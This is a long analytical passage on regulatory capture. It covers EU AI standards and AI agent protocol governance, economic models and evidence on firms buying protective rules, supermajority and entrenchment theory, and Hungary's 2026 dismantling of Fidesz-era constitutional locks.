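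EN 18286 took a little over three years from the Commission's request, which was late for the law's timetable but faster than the European average of six years. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average to four years, with clearer deadlines and wider use of specifications written elsewhere. CEN also plans to publish most standards after a successful public enquiry, without a final vote. Both changes would leave less room for obstruction, but they would also give more influence to whoever has a finished text ready, as Microsoft did with OOXML.

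### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, need a common way to connect to calendars, databases and other tools. The most widely used standard for this is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 and its main rivals adopted within months. Anthropic controlled the protocol alone until December 2025, when it transferred control to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, and its backers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its own protocol, Agent2Agent, which agents use to communicate with each other.

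The companies that pay for the new foundation sit on its board, which controls the budget and admits new projects. The engineers who maintain each protocol still make the technical decisions. Under governance rules from 2025, maintainers serve as individuals, as at the IETF, and no company has a reserved seat. But the lead maintainers, who created the protocol at Anthropic, could veto changes. The arrangement does not require that consumers or makers of small tools have a say.

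A protocol can favour some firms in ways few users would notice, for example through rules on who stores a user's passwords or how an agent finds new tools. Anyone may legally copy the protocol and change it, so critics have more power than they do against a patented standard. But a rival version with better rules is of little use until thousands of toolmakers support it.

### Expertise, balance and law

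The Commission defends industry's role mainly on the grounds that companies know how the products work and will have to apply the standards. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own advisory groups because they would exclude every company that sells AI. Companies' knowledge and their role in applying the standards are strong reasons to include them, since a committee without them might well write tests that nobody can carry out, but weaker reasons to let them hold most of the votes. Engineers also have no special knowledge of how much discrimination a society should accept.

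Under ANSI's traditional balance rule, no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee, or a majority on any other committee. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, corporate members alone hold more than a third of the seats on JTC 21, and they hold a majority if consultants are counted with the companies they may advise. By the committee's own questionnaire, no single interest has a majority. A balance rule therefore works only if participants have to disclose their employers and clients. Even then, it would not have stopped the steel firms in 1980 unless it also covered the annual meeting.

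Public money helps bring in other interests. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers, and their yearly grants total about €4.2 million for all subjects, not only AI. The trade unions receive €366,000, enough for three full-time experts if each costs €120,000 a year, while the national bodies that vote are spread over 34 countries. In slides that CEN-CENELEC (2026) published, the unions describe their formal right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

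Funding has still had some effect. The body for small firms chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page lists an expert from its EU-funded programme as convenor. Wider participation may slow standard-setting, if the IETF's experience with university authors applies here.

The remaining option is for legislators to make the contested choices themselves and leave only the measurement to engineers. For instance, the law could limit the difference in a hiring program's error rates between men and women, and a committee could specify how to test for it. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, by the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, takes a similar position on employment, insisting that standards must not regulate workers' rights. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common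 specifications" if the standards fall short, though in early 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so.

Legislators would know less about the technology than a standards committee does, and a limit set in statute may soon be out of date. Companies also lobby legislatures, as they did heavily over the AI Act. But a legislature debates and votes in public, so a company that wants a weaker limit has to ask for it where its opponents can see.

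## How market winners use profits to protect themselves by rule

Companies that can afford lobbyists, or years of work on a standards committee, have usually already done well in their markets. Many of them won fairly, by selling something better or cheaper than their rivals. But fair competition can undermine itself, because the winners can spend their profits on influence, which may produce a rule that keeps out the next firm with a better product.

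### One talent, several uses

The economist William Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, thought that every society has enterprising people, though commentators often blame slow growth on a shortage of them. He thought societies differ mostly in how these people use their talent. He defined entrepreneurs as people who find ingenious ways to increase their own wealth, power and prestige. They may design a better loom or discover an unused legal device for seeking rents, which can take as much ingenuity. Baumol argued that people choose between these uses largely by how much money and social standing each brings, which the rules of the game determine.

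Ancient Rome was one of Baumol's cases. Upper-class Romans could respectably grow rich from land, lending and public office, but left industry and trade largely to freed slaves. Cicero, an honest governor by the standards of his time, earned 2.2 million sesterces from his term in one province, more than three times the yearly income he thought enough for a life of luxury. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC, but there is little evidence that they used it over the next 300 years. In medieval Europe, where Baumol thought industry paid better, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris by the early 1300s. He did not regard such comparisons as proof, and some historians attribute Rome's neglect of the mill to its abundance of slaves.

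A firm that has grown rich under one set of rules has both the motive and the means to change them. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, observed that some of the largest corporations of 2015 had more lawyers than the US Justice Department. He warned of a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which economic and political power reinforce each other. In his view, the risk depends on conditions such as campaign finance law, the state of the media and the independence of prosecutors and courts.

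In a reply, AIER, an American free-market institute, accuses Zingales of overlooking the opposite danger, that a government may take effective control of corporations. Both dangers can exist at once, because a politician who can protect a firm can also charge for that protection, and may have reasons to keep the firm in need of it.

### Why the winner can afford the rule

Suppose a rule would raise a firm's profit by 5% and cost 10 to obtain. A firm with a profit of 100 would gain 5, which is less than the cost. A firm with a profit of 1,000 would gain 50, or 40 after the cost. Obtaining the rule is worthwhile for any firm with a profit above 200.

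The advantage grows if there are more rules to buy. If the large firm obtains ten such rules, each costing 10 a year, its profit rises to about 1,629, or 1,529 after paying for them. The small firm still earns 100, so its profit goes from a tenth of the large firm's to about a fifteenth, although neither firm has improved its product.

The example assumes that the gain from a rule grows with the firm's size while the cost of obtaining it stays the same. The cost may well rise too, since officials can ask more of a rich firm and a dominant firm attracts more opponents. Large firms keep their advantage as long as the cost rises more slowly than the gain.

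### Less to gain from a better product

A leader often gains less than a newcomer from innovation, because its new product replaces sales it already makes. Suppose a leader expects to earn 100 from its current design, and a new design would earn 120 and cost 40 to develop. A newcomer who took over the market with the new design would make a profit of 80. The leader would spend 40 to earn an extra 20, so it won't develop the design if it has no competitors. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this in 1962, and it is now called the replacement effect.

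The threat of losing its whole market to a newcomer gives the leader a reason to develop the new design itself and make 80. But if a rule that bars the newcomer costs 10, the leader can keep selling the old design and make 90, so it buys the rule and customers never get the new design.

### A politician who needs the rival

In this example a rule has a fixed price. Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, instead model a politician who has interests of their own. In their model, market power and political power reinforce each other, but only up to a point.

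In a model from an earlier working paper by the same economists, Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021), the leading firm decides each period whether to pay for one step of better technology. The politician then decides whether to impose a minimum technical standard that only the leader can meet. With the standard, the leader has the market to itself and gives the politician a fixed share of the value of protection, which is the difference between its profit as a monopolist and its profit when competing with the rival. Without the standard, the two firms compete, and the rival advances one step at no cost by copying.

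In the table, the politician receives a quarter of the value of protection and the leader's own technology stays the same.

| Rival's distance behind | Leader's profit alone | Leader's profit against the rival | Politician receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 100 | 68 | 8 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 78 | 5.5 |
| 4 steps | 100 | 90 | 2.5 |

The politician earns most when the rival is close behind, because a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from competition. Suppose the politician values income in the next period at 90% of the same income now, and the rival is two steps behind. Protecting the leader permanently brings 8 in every period, worth 80 in total. Letting the rival compete for one period brings nothing now but 10 in every later period, worth 90. The politician therefore withdraws protection until the rival has caught up enough to threaten the leader.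 The three economists call this managed competition.

The leader can foresee this. While it is one step ahead, it keeps 90 of its 100. If it took a second step, it would lose the politician's protection and keep roughly 70, before paying for development, so it stops improving. The market settles with one protected firm, stagnant technology and a rival that never sells anything but remains a threat. Technology ends up no better, and typically worse, than if the politician had always protected the leader.

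A secure politician does more harm in this model, whereas Olson's settled bandit does less harm if he expects a long reign. A politician who values the next period's income at only 70% of the same income now would take 8 now rather than wait for 10, so the leader could move two steps ahead without losing protection.

The result also depends on the rival being willing to wait outside the market forever. If an excluded rival would eventually give up, the politician has to let it compete from time to time, and in those periods the leader has a reason to improve. One firm still ends up alone in the market, but with better technology, at least if the politician's share is small. An outsider might then conclude that the firm had won on merit, although political protection had helped it.

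Foarta and colleagues also considered a politician who cares about the public and can make binding promises. That politician would use temporary protection to reward innovation, much as a patent does. Protection from competition can therefore encourage innovation if a firm has to innovate first to get it.

### Politicians on the payroll in Italy

Italy offers an unusually good test because local politicians there may keep an ordinary job while in office. After the corruption scandals of the early 1990s, the country gave local government more power, including over the permits and licences that firms need. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, combined records of Italian firms, workers and politicians for 1993–2014 and counted a firm as connected in any year it employed a local politician. On average across industries, only 4.5% of firms were connected, but these firms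 accounted for a third of employment, according to the Microeconomic Insights summary, *Connecting to power*.

The economists then ranked the firms in each market, defining a market as one narrow industry in one region in one year. Per 100 office workers, market leaders employed the most politicians and applied for the fewest patents. The pattern held when the economists adjusted the patent counts for quality.

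This "leadership paradox" fits the theory, but the difference in how many politicians firms employ is modest. In the working-paper version by Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018), the averages for the 20 largest firms in a market run from about 2.3 to 2.7 politicians per 100 office workers. The patent figures are also relative to firm size, so a leader may still produce more patents in total than a smaller rival.

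Employment at connected firms grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than at similar firms, but labour productivity grew 1.4 to 2.8 points more slowly. Firms that employed a high-ranking politician, such as a mayor, were about 24% less likely to close in a given year than unconnected firms of the same size and market share.

These comparisons cannot show that the connections caused the growth, because a firm with good prospects may also find it easier to hire a mayor. The researchers therefore studied local elections that one side won narrowly, for example by 51% to 49%. Chance largely decides such results, so firms that employed a politician from the winning side should otherwise resemble those that employed one from the losing side. After the election, firms connected to the winning side grew more than the others, but their productivity did not.

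That design makes it much less likely that other differences between connected and unconnected firms explain the results on growth. The evidence on innovation is weaker, because it comes from ordinary comparisons between firms, and a company may turn to politicians because it has already run out of ideas. Markets with a higher share of connected firms also had fewer new firms, but the difference was small. Where the share was ten percentage points higher, the entry rate was about 0.3 points lower.

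The politicians shared in the gains. They earned more than comparable co-workers, and the premium rose with their political rank.

Connections may also do some good by helping firms get through red tape. According to the researchers' rough estimates in Microeconomic Insights, bureaucratic burdens cost Italy about 4% of output, and connections recovered 1.2%. But they estimate that, over time, connections reduced the present value of output by 3% by slowing innovation and the replacement of weak firms by better ones. Connections were most common in the most heavily regulated industries, so cutting unnecessary permits might reduce firms' demand for political connections as well as the direct cost of the permits.

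### What happens to lobbying after a merger

A merger makes one firm larger at a known date, so researchers can compare lobbying before and after. In theory, a merger could increase or reduce lobbying. Suppose a barrier against newcomers would cost 10 to obtain and be worth 6 to each of two firms. Neither would pay for it alone, but a merged firm would, because it would gain 12. Now suppose the two firms are competing for a government contract worth 100. In the lottery-like contest described earlier, each would spend 25, while a merged firm would have no rival to outspend.

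Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021), in *Political Power and Market Power*, studied American companies from 1999 to 2017. They grouped firms that would eventually merge and added up each group's lobbying from the start, so that a merger could not raise the total simply by combining two budgets. In one analysis, they compared each group with itself before and after its mergers, adjusting for revenue, industry trends and the election calendar. In the other, they used economy-wide merger waves, which affect groups with more potential partners more strongly.

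After an average merger, lobbying spending rose by $74,000 to $106,000 per half-year, or about 22% of what merging firms usually spent. The increase was larger when the firms were big or came from the same industry, as one would expect if they had overlapping interests. Campaign contributions also rose, by $4,000 to $10,000, but not all of these estimates were statistically significant.

Cowgill and colleagues checked two other explanations for the increase in lobbying. Firms might lobby more to get the merger approved, but spending did not rise in the six months before it. They might also be responding to greater hostility from regulators, but the share of investor calls devoted to political risk did not increase. These checks make it more likely that size or coordination raised the spending, provided nothing else that affects lobbying tends to change when firms merge.

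The study covers only spending, so it cannot show what the firms asked for or whether they got it. It also doesn't apply to most companies, since 84% of the groups never lobbied. This is consistent with a minimum cost of influence that only larger firms find worth paying.

Fan and Zhou (2023), in *Market Power and Political Connections*, used "committee exile", in which members of Congress lose a committee seat and much of their influence with it, to study how political connections affect American firms. Firms with 10% more connections to important committee members had markups, the gap between price and cost, 0.58 percentage points higher, apparently because they faced less competition for government contracts. Fan and Zhou attribute 15–20% of the rise in average markups between 1993 and 2014 to political connections.

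These studies support separate parts of the cycle, but none follows the same firms from fair success to purchased influence and then to a rule that blocks a better competitor.

### Good and bad concentration

Large firms also take over markets by being better than their rivals. Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon distinguish good concentration, which comes from efficiency, from bad concentration, which comes from suppressing rivals. Economists who agree that American firms have gained market power in recent decades disagree about how much of it came from efficiency and how much from suppressing rivals. Philippon puts much of the blame on lax antitrust enforcement.

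The two kinds can occur in the same company at different times. When its main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, the telephone company AT&T responded by building its network quickly and buying up competitors. The US government threatened an antitrust case, and the two sides settled in 1913. The settlement let AT&T and the remaining independent companies swap customers, so that each had a monopoly in its own area. Foarta and colleagues report that AT&T then underinvested for decades, and that New York and other large cities suffered serious network failures by the 1970s.

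AT&T's history also shows that protection can end. The company wanted to be the only provider of mobile phone service, but the regulator decided to license two providers in each area. In 1982 AT&T agreed to the government's terms for breaking up its telephone monopoly. Its former regional companies later merged, and one of them bought AT&T, so monopoly power returned in many parts of the business. Foarta and colleagues use the case to illustrate their model, not to test it. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, was one of the most inventive in the world, although many of its inventions reached customers late.

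National politicians may act against a dominant firm even when the officials who regulate its industry are content with it. This also happened to the airlines and truckers that lost their protection around 1980.

Rivals can also restrain a leader, because a challenger often pays to oppose a rule that the leader wants, as IBM did with Microsoft's file format. That opposition would end if the leader and the challenger merged. Customers do not always benefit from these fights, because the challenger may want a privilege of its own.

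Firms may also waste money on politics. *Political activism and firm innovation*, a finance paper, lists nine studies that found political activity valuable to firms, and two with evidence that connections may destroy value. Other firms may stop spending because they have no rivals left to keep out, as happens in the version of the politician's model where the rival gives up. This may be another reason lobbying budgets look small beside the money at stake.

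### Changing the payoffs

Baumol thought it easier to change the rewards for enterprise than to change what people want. One of his examples was England's Statute of Monopolies, a seventeenth-century law in which Parliament restricted the Crown's power to grant monopolies. He suggested that it may have moved some fortune-seekers, reluctantly, into agriculture and industry.

Baumol also pointed to lawsuits between competitors. American antitrust law awards a successful plaintiff three times its losses, which gives firms a reason to sue rivals who merely compete hard. In Japan, when he was writing, a firm needed the Fair Trade Commission's permission to sue, and the commission rarely gave it. The Japanese rule saved money on lawyers, but an antitrust suit is also one of the few ways a small firm can challenge a dominant one. Hydrolevel, the maker of boiler devices, won its case in an American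 court. Under the Japanese rule it would have needed the commission's permission, and its larger rival would have had to lobby only that one agency to block the suit.

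## Supermajorities, entrenchment and amendment rules as defences

England's Parliament limited the Crown's power to grant monopolies, but a legislature that restricts privileges can later grant them again. Reformers who want a rule to last can entrench it, which means making it harder to change than ordinary rules, usually by requiring a supermajority (a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds).

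### How many votes to require

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock ask how many votes a self-interested person would want decisions to require, if they had to choose the number before knowing what the decisions would be. Requiring more votes reduces the harm that others can do to that person by passing measures they oppose. Unanimity eliminates this harm, because the person can then refuse consent. Requiring more votes also increases the time and effort people spend on reaching agreement. The best rule minimises the total of the harm and the time and effort.

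Suppose a group has 100 voters and a decision needs k votes to pass. Let the harm be (100 − k)²/100 and the effort of deciding k²/100. Requiring one more vote is worthwhile as long as it reduces the harm by more than it increases the effort. The two balance when 2(100 − k)/100 = 2k/100, so the best k is 50. If the harm counts three times as much, the condition becomes 3(100 − k) = k, and the best k is 75.

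| Votes required | Harm | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if harm counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 62.5 | 175 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 75 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 62.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A real group of 100 would need 51 votes, because with a threshold of 50 each half could pass the opposite of what the other had passed. The curves are invented, and requiring half the votes is best in the simple case only because the curves mirror each other. If reaching a decision were three times as burdensome as in the table, the best k would be 25.

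The cost of deciding probably rises much more steeply as the required majority nears unanimity. If 60 of 100 members must agree and one asks too much for their vote, the others can turn to somebody else, but if all 100 must agree, any member can hold out for the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock thought bargaining costs in a large group might then approach infinity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, treats these costs as the only economic reason to accept less than unanimity.

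The best threshold also depends on the subject. People can lose a lot from decisions that alter property or other basic rights, so Buchanan and Tullock expected them to insist on something close to unanimity. They give the example of a city that will not change the permitted use of a plot of land unless nearly all the neighbouring owners agree. For fire safety or mosquito control, doing nothing does a lot of harm, so a lower threshold makes sense.

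### Ways to lock a rule

The United States Constitution requires supermajorities at two stages of amendment. Under Article V, two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention requested by two thirds of the states, may propose an amendment. Three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it. Sweden relies more on delay, requiring its parliament to pass a constitutional change twice with a general election in between, so voters can dismiss a majority whose plans they dislike.

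An eternity clause forbids certain constitutional amendments altogether. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law bars any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles of human dignity and democracy in Articles 1 and 20. The drafters had seen the Reichstag hand its powers to Hitler in 1933 by a two-thirds vote, after the arrest of many opposition members, so they had little faith in a supermajority alone.

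Unlike an entrenched law, a law with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the people who benefit must win a majority again to keep their privilege. But each renewal date also starts a new lobbying contest and gives politicians another chance to charge those people for protection.

Other devices try to recreate the uncertainty that Buchanan and Tullock relied on. A constitution may require laws to be general, so that legislators cannot vote a subsidy to one named firm, or it may delay laws long enough that those voting on them cannot tell who will gain. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, proposed in 1789 and ratified in 1992, delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election to the House of Representatives.

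Private organisations have locks too. Company founders, including those of some AI companies, can keep control through special shares.

### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

Entrenchment can fail if the people it binds may change the rule that creates it. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969) that such a change was logically impossible. Suppose an article allows amendments only by procedure A, and legislators use procedure A to replace it with an article that allows amendments only by procedure B. The new article owes its validity to the old one but contradicts it, and Ross held that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contradict its premise. He resolved the puzzle by assuming an unwritten higher rule, which tells citizens to obey the authority the constitution names until that authority names a successor.

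The philosopher Peter Suber (1990) objected in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* that legislatures do change their own amendment rules, and that judges and citizens accept the results. He argued that the law's validity depends on that acceptance, and that lawyers can tolerate a contradiction that would invalidate a proof. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players move by proposing changes to the rules. It begins with a protected set of rules that players can alter only after voting unanimously to remove the protection, and they can change that requirement too.

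Suber's account fits what happens better, and the practical danger is that a smaller majority can repeal a rule that requires a larger one. In the 1990s Hungary's parliament added a constitutional clause requiring four fifths of its members to approve the procedure for writing a new constitution. But two thirds could amend the constitution, including that clause, and in 2010 a new government with just over two thirds of the seats deleted it.

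Anyone who writes rules that members, or one day AI agents, must not change also has to protect the amendment clause. Most German constitutional lawyers think Article 79(3) of the Basic Law implicitly protects itself, although its text does not say so.

### Locks on captured rules

The main objection to entrenchment is that it protects whatever rules are in force. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 of 100 members can block a repeal, whether the law guarantees free speech or limits the number of taxis. If Ireland had written its cap on taxi licences into the constitution, neither the High Court nor the minister could have ended it in 2000.

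Suppose a lobby must buy every vote it gets in a 100-member legislature, at one unit each. If passage and repeal both require a simple majority, it pays for 51 votes to pass a privilege and 50 to block each later attempt at repeal. If both require two thirds, it pays for 67 votes and then 34 at each attempt. If passage requires a simple majority but repeal requires two thirds, it pays for 51 and then 34.

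| Attempts at repeal | Simple majority throughout | Two thirds throughout | Passed by majority, then locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 67 | 51 |
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 85 |
| 5 | 301 | 237 | 221 |
| 10 | 551 | 407 | 391 |

The two-thirds requirement means the lobby must spend more to win the privilege but less to keep it. By the second attempt at repeal, the lobby is better off with the requirement than without it. The example leaves out a benefit of the requirement, which is that some members vote on the merits, and a lobby that can never reach 67 votes gets nothing. The requirement is therefore most useful where few bad rules exist when it takes effect. In the kind of old society Olson described, where coalitions won many privileges long ago, it would mostly help the coalitions.

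A rule may also become a privilege after it is adopted. Dublin's cap on taxi licences, for example, did more harm as demand grew. A legislature that could act by simple majority might notice and respond, but under a stricter voting rule the licence holders would need the support of fewer legislators to block reform.

Article V has protected a harmful rule. Until 1808 it barred any amendment to the clause that prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves. In March 1861 both houses of Congress, each by a two-thirds vote, proposed an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began the next month, and too few states ratified the proposed amendment.

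The threshold for repeal can also let small groups block it. Thirteen states can stop an amendment, and the thirteen least populous together have about 4% of the country's population.

Buchanan and Tullock allowed for some of this. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* treats the failure to undertake a worthwhile joint action as a cost. By that reasoning, blocked repeals also count as costs. If there are many, the cost of requiring agreement rises and the best k falls, as it did when decision costs tripled. But someone choosing a rule for an imagined future has no list of existing privileges to consult.

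One answer is to require a two-thirds majority in the legislature to grant a privilege but only a simple majority to withdraw it. In the example, the lobby would then pay 67 at the start and 50 at every later attempt at repeal, the most expensive combination. The difficulty is defining a privilege. Licence holders would describe their cap as a safety measure and its repeal as a privilege for newcomers, and judges would have to decide who was right.

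### The case for majority rule

The political scientist Anthony McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argued that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do. A supermajority rule lets a minority block change, which helps minorities that like things as they are but hurts those that need change because they suffer under existing law.

The political scientist Douglas Rae made this point precise in a result published in 1969. Suppose you and two other people vote on proposals, and each of you is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, you get the outcome you opposed only when both of the others disagree with you, which happens 25% of the time. If a proposal needs all three votes, nothing you oppose can pass. But you favour half of all proposals, and three quarters of those fail, so you are disappointed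 37.5% of the time.

Rae's comparison gives equal weight to a blocked improvement and an unwanted change. If an unwanted change hurts you three times as much as a blocked improvement, your average loss is 0.5 units under majority rule and 0.375 under unanimity. The two rules are equally good when it hurts twice as much. Much of the dispute between McGann and the defenders of supermajorities depends on this ratio, which is high for someone who might lose a home and low for someone who is shut out of a trade.

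McGann's other argument is that unstable majorities protect the losers. Suppose three equal groups divide €90, and any two of them can decide. If A and B take €45 each, C can offer A €50 and keep €40. B can then make C a better offer, and so on without end. Economists often regard such cycles as a defect, but McGann argued that they give losers hope of joining the next majority and winners a reason not to treat them too badly. If all three groups had to agree to any change, A and B could keep their €45 each for ever.

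The protection is weak for a group that nobody wants as a partner. A small religious or ethnic minority that most voters dislike may lose every time, so it needs rights that a majority cannot remove. Constant change also harms anyone who has to plan ahead, such as a mill owner who fears that the next majority will seize the mill.

A more basic difficulty is that a majority could change the election rules so that nobody can outvote it later. McGann's argument depends on losers having a fair chance of winning next time, so even someone who accepts it has good reason to protect free elections from ordinary majorities. This supports locking a short list of rules on voting, speech and the courts, but not rules on taxation, land or taxis.

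### How long constitutions last and how often they change

Constitutions must be hard enough to change that they restrain people, but if they are too hard to change, people may replace them. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) examined constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that they typically last about 19 years. Thomas Jefferson had proposed the same lifespan because he thought each generation should write its own constitution. Constitutions lasted longer if more groups had taken part in making them, if they were more detailed and if they were easier to amend.

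The finding on amendment suggests that the strictest amendment rules are self-defeating, but it is only a correlation. Countries whose parties trust one another may choose flexible rules and also have fewer upheavals, so trust may explain the stability that seems to come from flexibility.

Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) compared the constitutions of 32 countries and of the American states. Lutz scored the difficulty of each country's amendment procedure by the steps and votes it required. Constitutions with harder procedures were amended less often. Longer constitutions were amended more often, presumably because they contain more details that go out of date.

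In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) questioned how much formal rules affect how often constitutions are amended. Existing scales of amendment difficulty differed on which constitutions were hard to amend. Ginsburg and Melton proposed that countries have an amendment culture, a shared attitude to whether changing the constitution is normal. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and this predicted the amendment rate of the current one better than the formal rules did.

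A country's past amendment habits may reflect its party system as well as its attitudes, and the system that made amendment easy under the old constitution may still exist under the new one. The measure of culture would then partly capture the distribution of seats. A two-thirds rule is hard to meet when two parties each hold half the seats, but a party with 70% can meet it alone. Hungary's parliament had amended the country's 2011 constitution fifteen times by spring 2026, about once a year, even though the amendment rule looks demanding.

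### How Fidesz locked its rules

Hungary is the best recent test of how entrenched rules work when a party captures the state and then loses an election. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, won the 2010 election with about 53% of the vote. BTI's *Hungary* (2026) attributes the win to widespread dissatisfaction with the previous government after the financial crisis. The electoral system turned Fidesz's vote share into 68% of the seats, enough to amend the constitution without any other party. The government deleted the four-fifths clause and then wrote a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which parliament passed in April 2011 with the votes of the governing parties.

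Fidesz then made much of ordinary policy subject to a two-thirds vote. Hungary already had cardinal laws, which parliament can change only if two thirds of the members present agree. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, counts around 35 subjects that the Fundamental Law reserved for cardinal laws, including taxation and family policy. The headline of Molnár (2026), *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, refers to Orbán's stated aim of tying the hands of the next ten governments.

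The party also gave its appointees terms that would outlast a defeat. Scheppele (2026) reports in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* that the Constitutional Court had fifteen judges with twelve-year terms, only five of which would end within four years of the 2026 election. She also describes a trap in the budget rules. The president could dissolve Parliament if it did not pass a budget by 31 March each year, and a three-member Budget Council could veto the budget by two votes to one. Fidesz had chosen the president and all three council members, whose terms ran to 2029, 2031 and 2034.

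A new electoral law helped Fidesz keep the two-thirds majority it needed. Under Hungary's winner compensation rule, a winning candidate's surplus votes are added to their party's national list, where they help win further seats. A candidate who wins by 40,000 votes to 25,000 adds almost 15,000 votes to the list. In 2014 Fidesz received about 45% of the vote and 133 of the 199 seats, the fewest that make a two-thirds majority. In 2022 it received 54% of the vote and 67.8% of the seats (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*).

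### Undoing the locks after 2026

On 12 April 2026 a new party, Tisza, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, defeated Orbán. It won 141 of the 199 seats, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026), eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. Sadurski points out that Tisza won about 54% of the vote, the same share as Fidesz in 2022. Orbán's electoral law helped his opponent turn that share into a majority large enough to amend the constitution.

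If seats had matched votes, Tisza would have had about 107 and Fidesz about 76. Magyar could have governed, but Fidesz would have had more than the 67 members needed to block changes to the constitution, and could have blocked most changes to the cardinal laws too. The old government's rules on tax, land and the courts would have stayed in place even though a clear majority of voters had replaced it.

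Poland suggests how that might have gone. An alliance led by Donald Tusk ousted the Law and Justice party in 2023 but did not win a constitutional majority. Scheppele reports that a president from the old ruling camp and a Constitutional Tribunal full of its appointees held up reform, and that the government had made only modest gains nearly three years later. The two countries differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that the size of Tisza's majority mattered more than the content of the locks.

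Tisza used its majority quickly. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which in practice bars Orbán from returning. On 13 July it passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*, 2026). The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen, and ended the Budget Council's veto. It also restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which forced out four of the fifteen, including the court's president.

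The amendment moved public finances, state assets and farmland back to ordinary legislation. Molnár quotes the official reasoning that two-thirds laws had unnecessarily restricted democratic majorities too small to amend the constitution. Laws on voting rights, the president's legal position and the workings of the Constitutional Court still needed a two-thirds majority. A follower of McGann might accept a similar short list of subjects.

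Fidesz called the amendment constitutional revenge, and some of the party's longtime critics also objected. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticises the plans to force out the president and the head of the court as reminiscent of the Fidesz era and lacking in due process. Gizińska notes that any later government with two thirds of the seats could use the same method to remove officials it dislikes before their terms end.

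Three lawyers from the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, took a more mixed view. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) observed that officials whom nobody can dismiss restrain the government in a working democracy but prop up the regime in a captured one. They therefore accepted that Parliament could justify removing the president, but objected that the public had five days to comment and that the government gave thin reasons.

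Fazekas and colleagues proposed ending the term of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without a meaningful role for the opposition. This would have removed more judges than the age limit, but it addresses the actual complaint, which is how they got their posts. They also wanted opposition parties to have a real say in choosing successors, with safeguards against stalling. In August, however, the government planned to leave the nomination system unchanged, according to Sereg (2026), in *A Tisza-kormány változatlanul hagyná a sokat bírált alkotmánybíró-jelölési rendszert*.

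The Seventeenth Amendment also bars anyone who has already served twelve years in parliament from standing again. The limit is worded generally and takes effect only from the next election, two of the features that are supposed to hide who will gain from a rule. But because past service counts, everyone could work out who would gain. Gizińska finds that 22 of the 52 Fidesz members cannot stand again, while Tisza, as a new party, loses far fewer. Fazekas and colleagues call the limit the most problematic provision in the amendment.

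Magyar has promised wide consultation before a new constitution is adopted. On 4 December 2026 the government published a bill to set up a 40-member body to help prepare it. According to *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026), the governing party's parliamentary group would name ten members, the opposition groups six, and parties outside parliament four. Civil society groups would name seven, legal scholars and the academy of sciences ten, and the bar, the judges' council and the prosecutor general one each. The public may comment until 15 January, and Magyar expects the work to take about a year and end in a referendum.

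The body can only advise, and the government will write the final text. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026), an article in a newspaper long close to Fidesz, reports that the political scientist Gábor Török nevertheless sees self-restraint in the plan. Without an agreement that the governing party cannot overrule, the opposition's six members will have influence only if Tisza chooses to listen.

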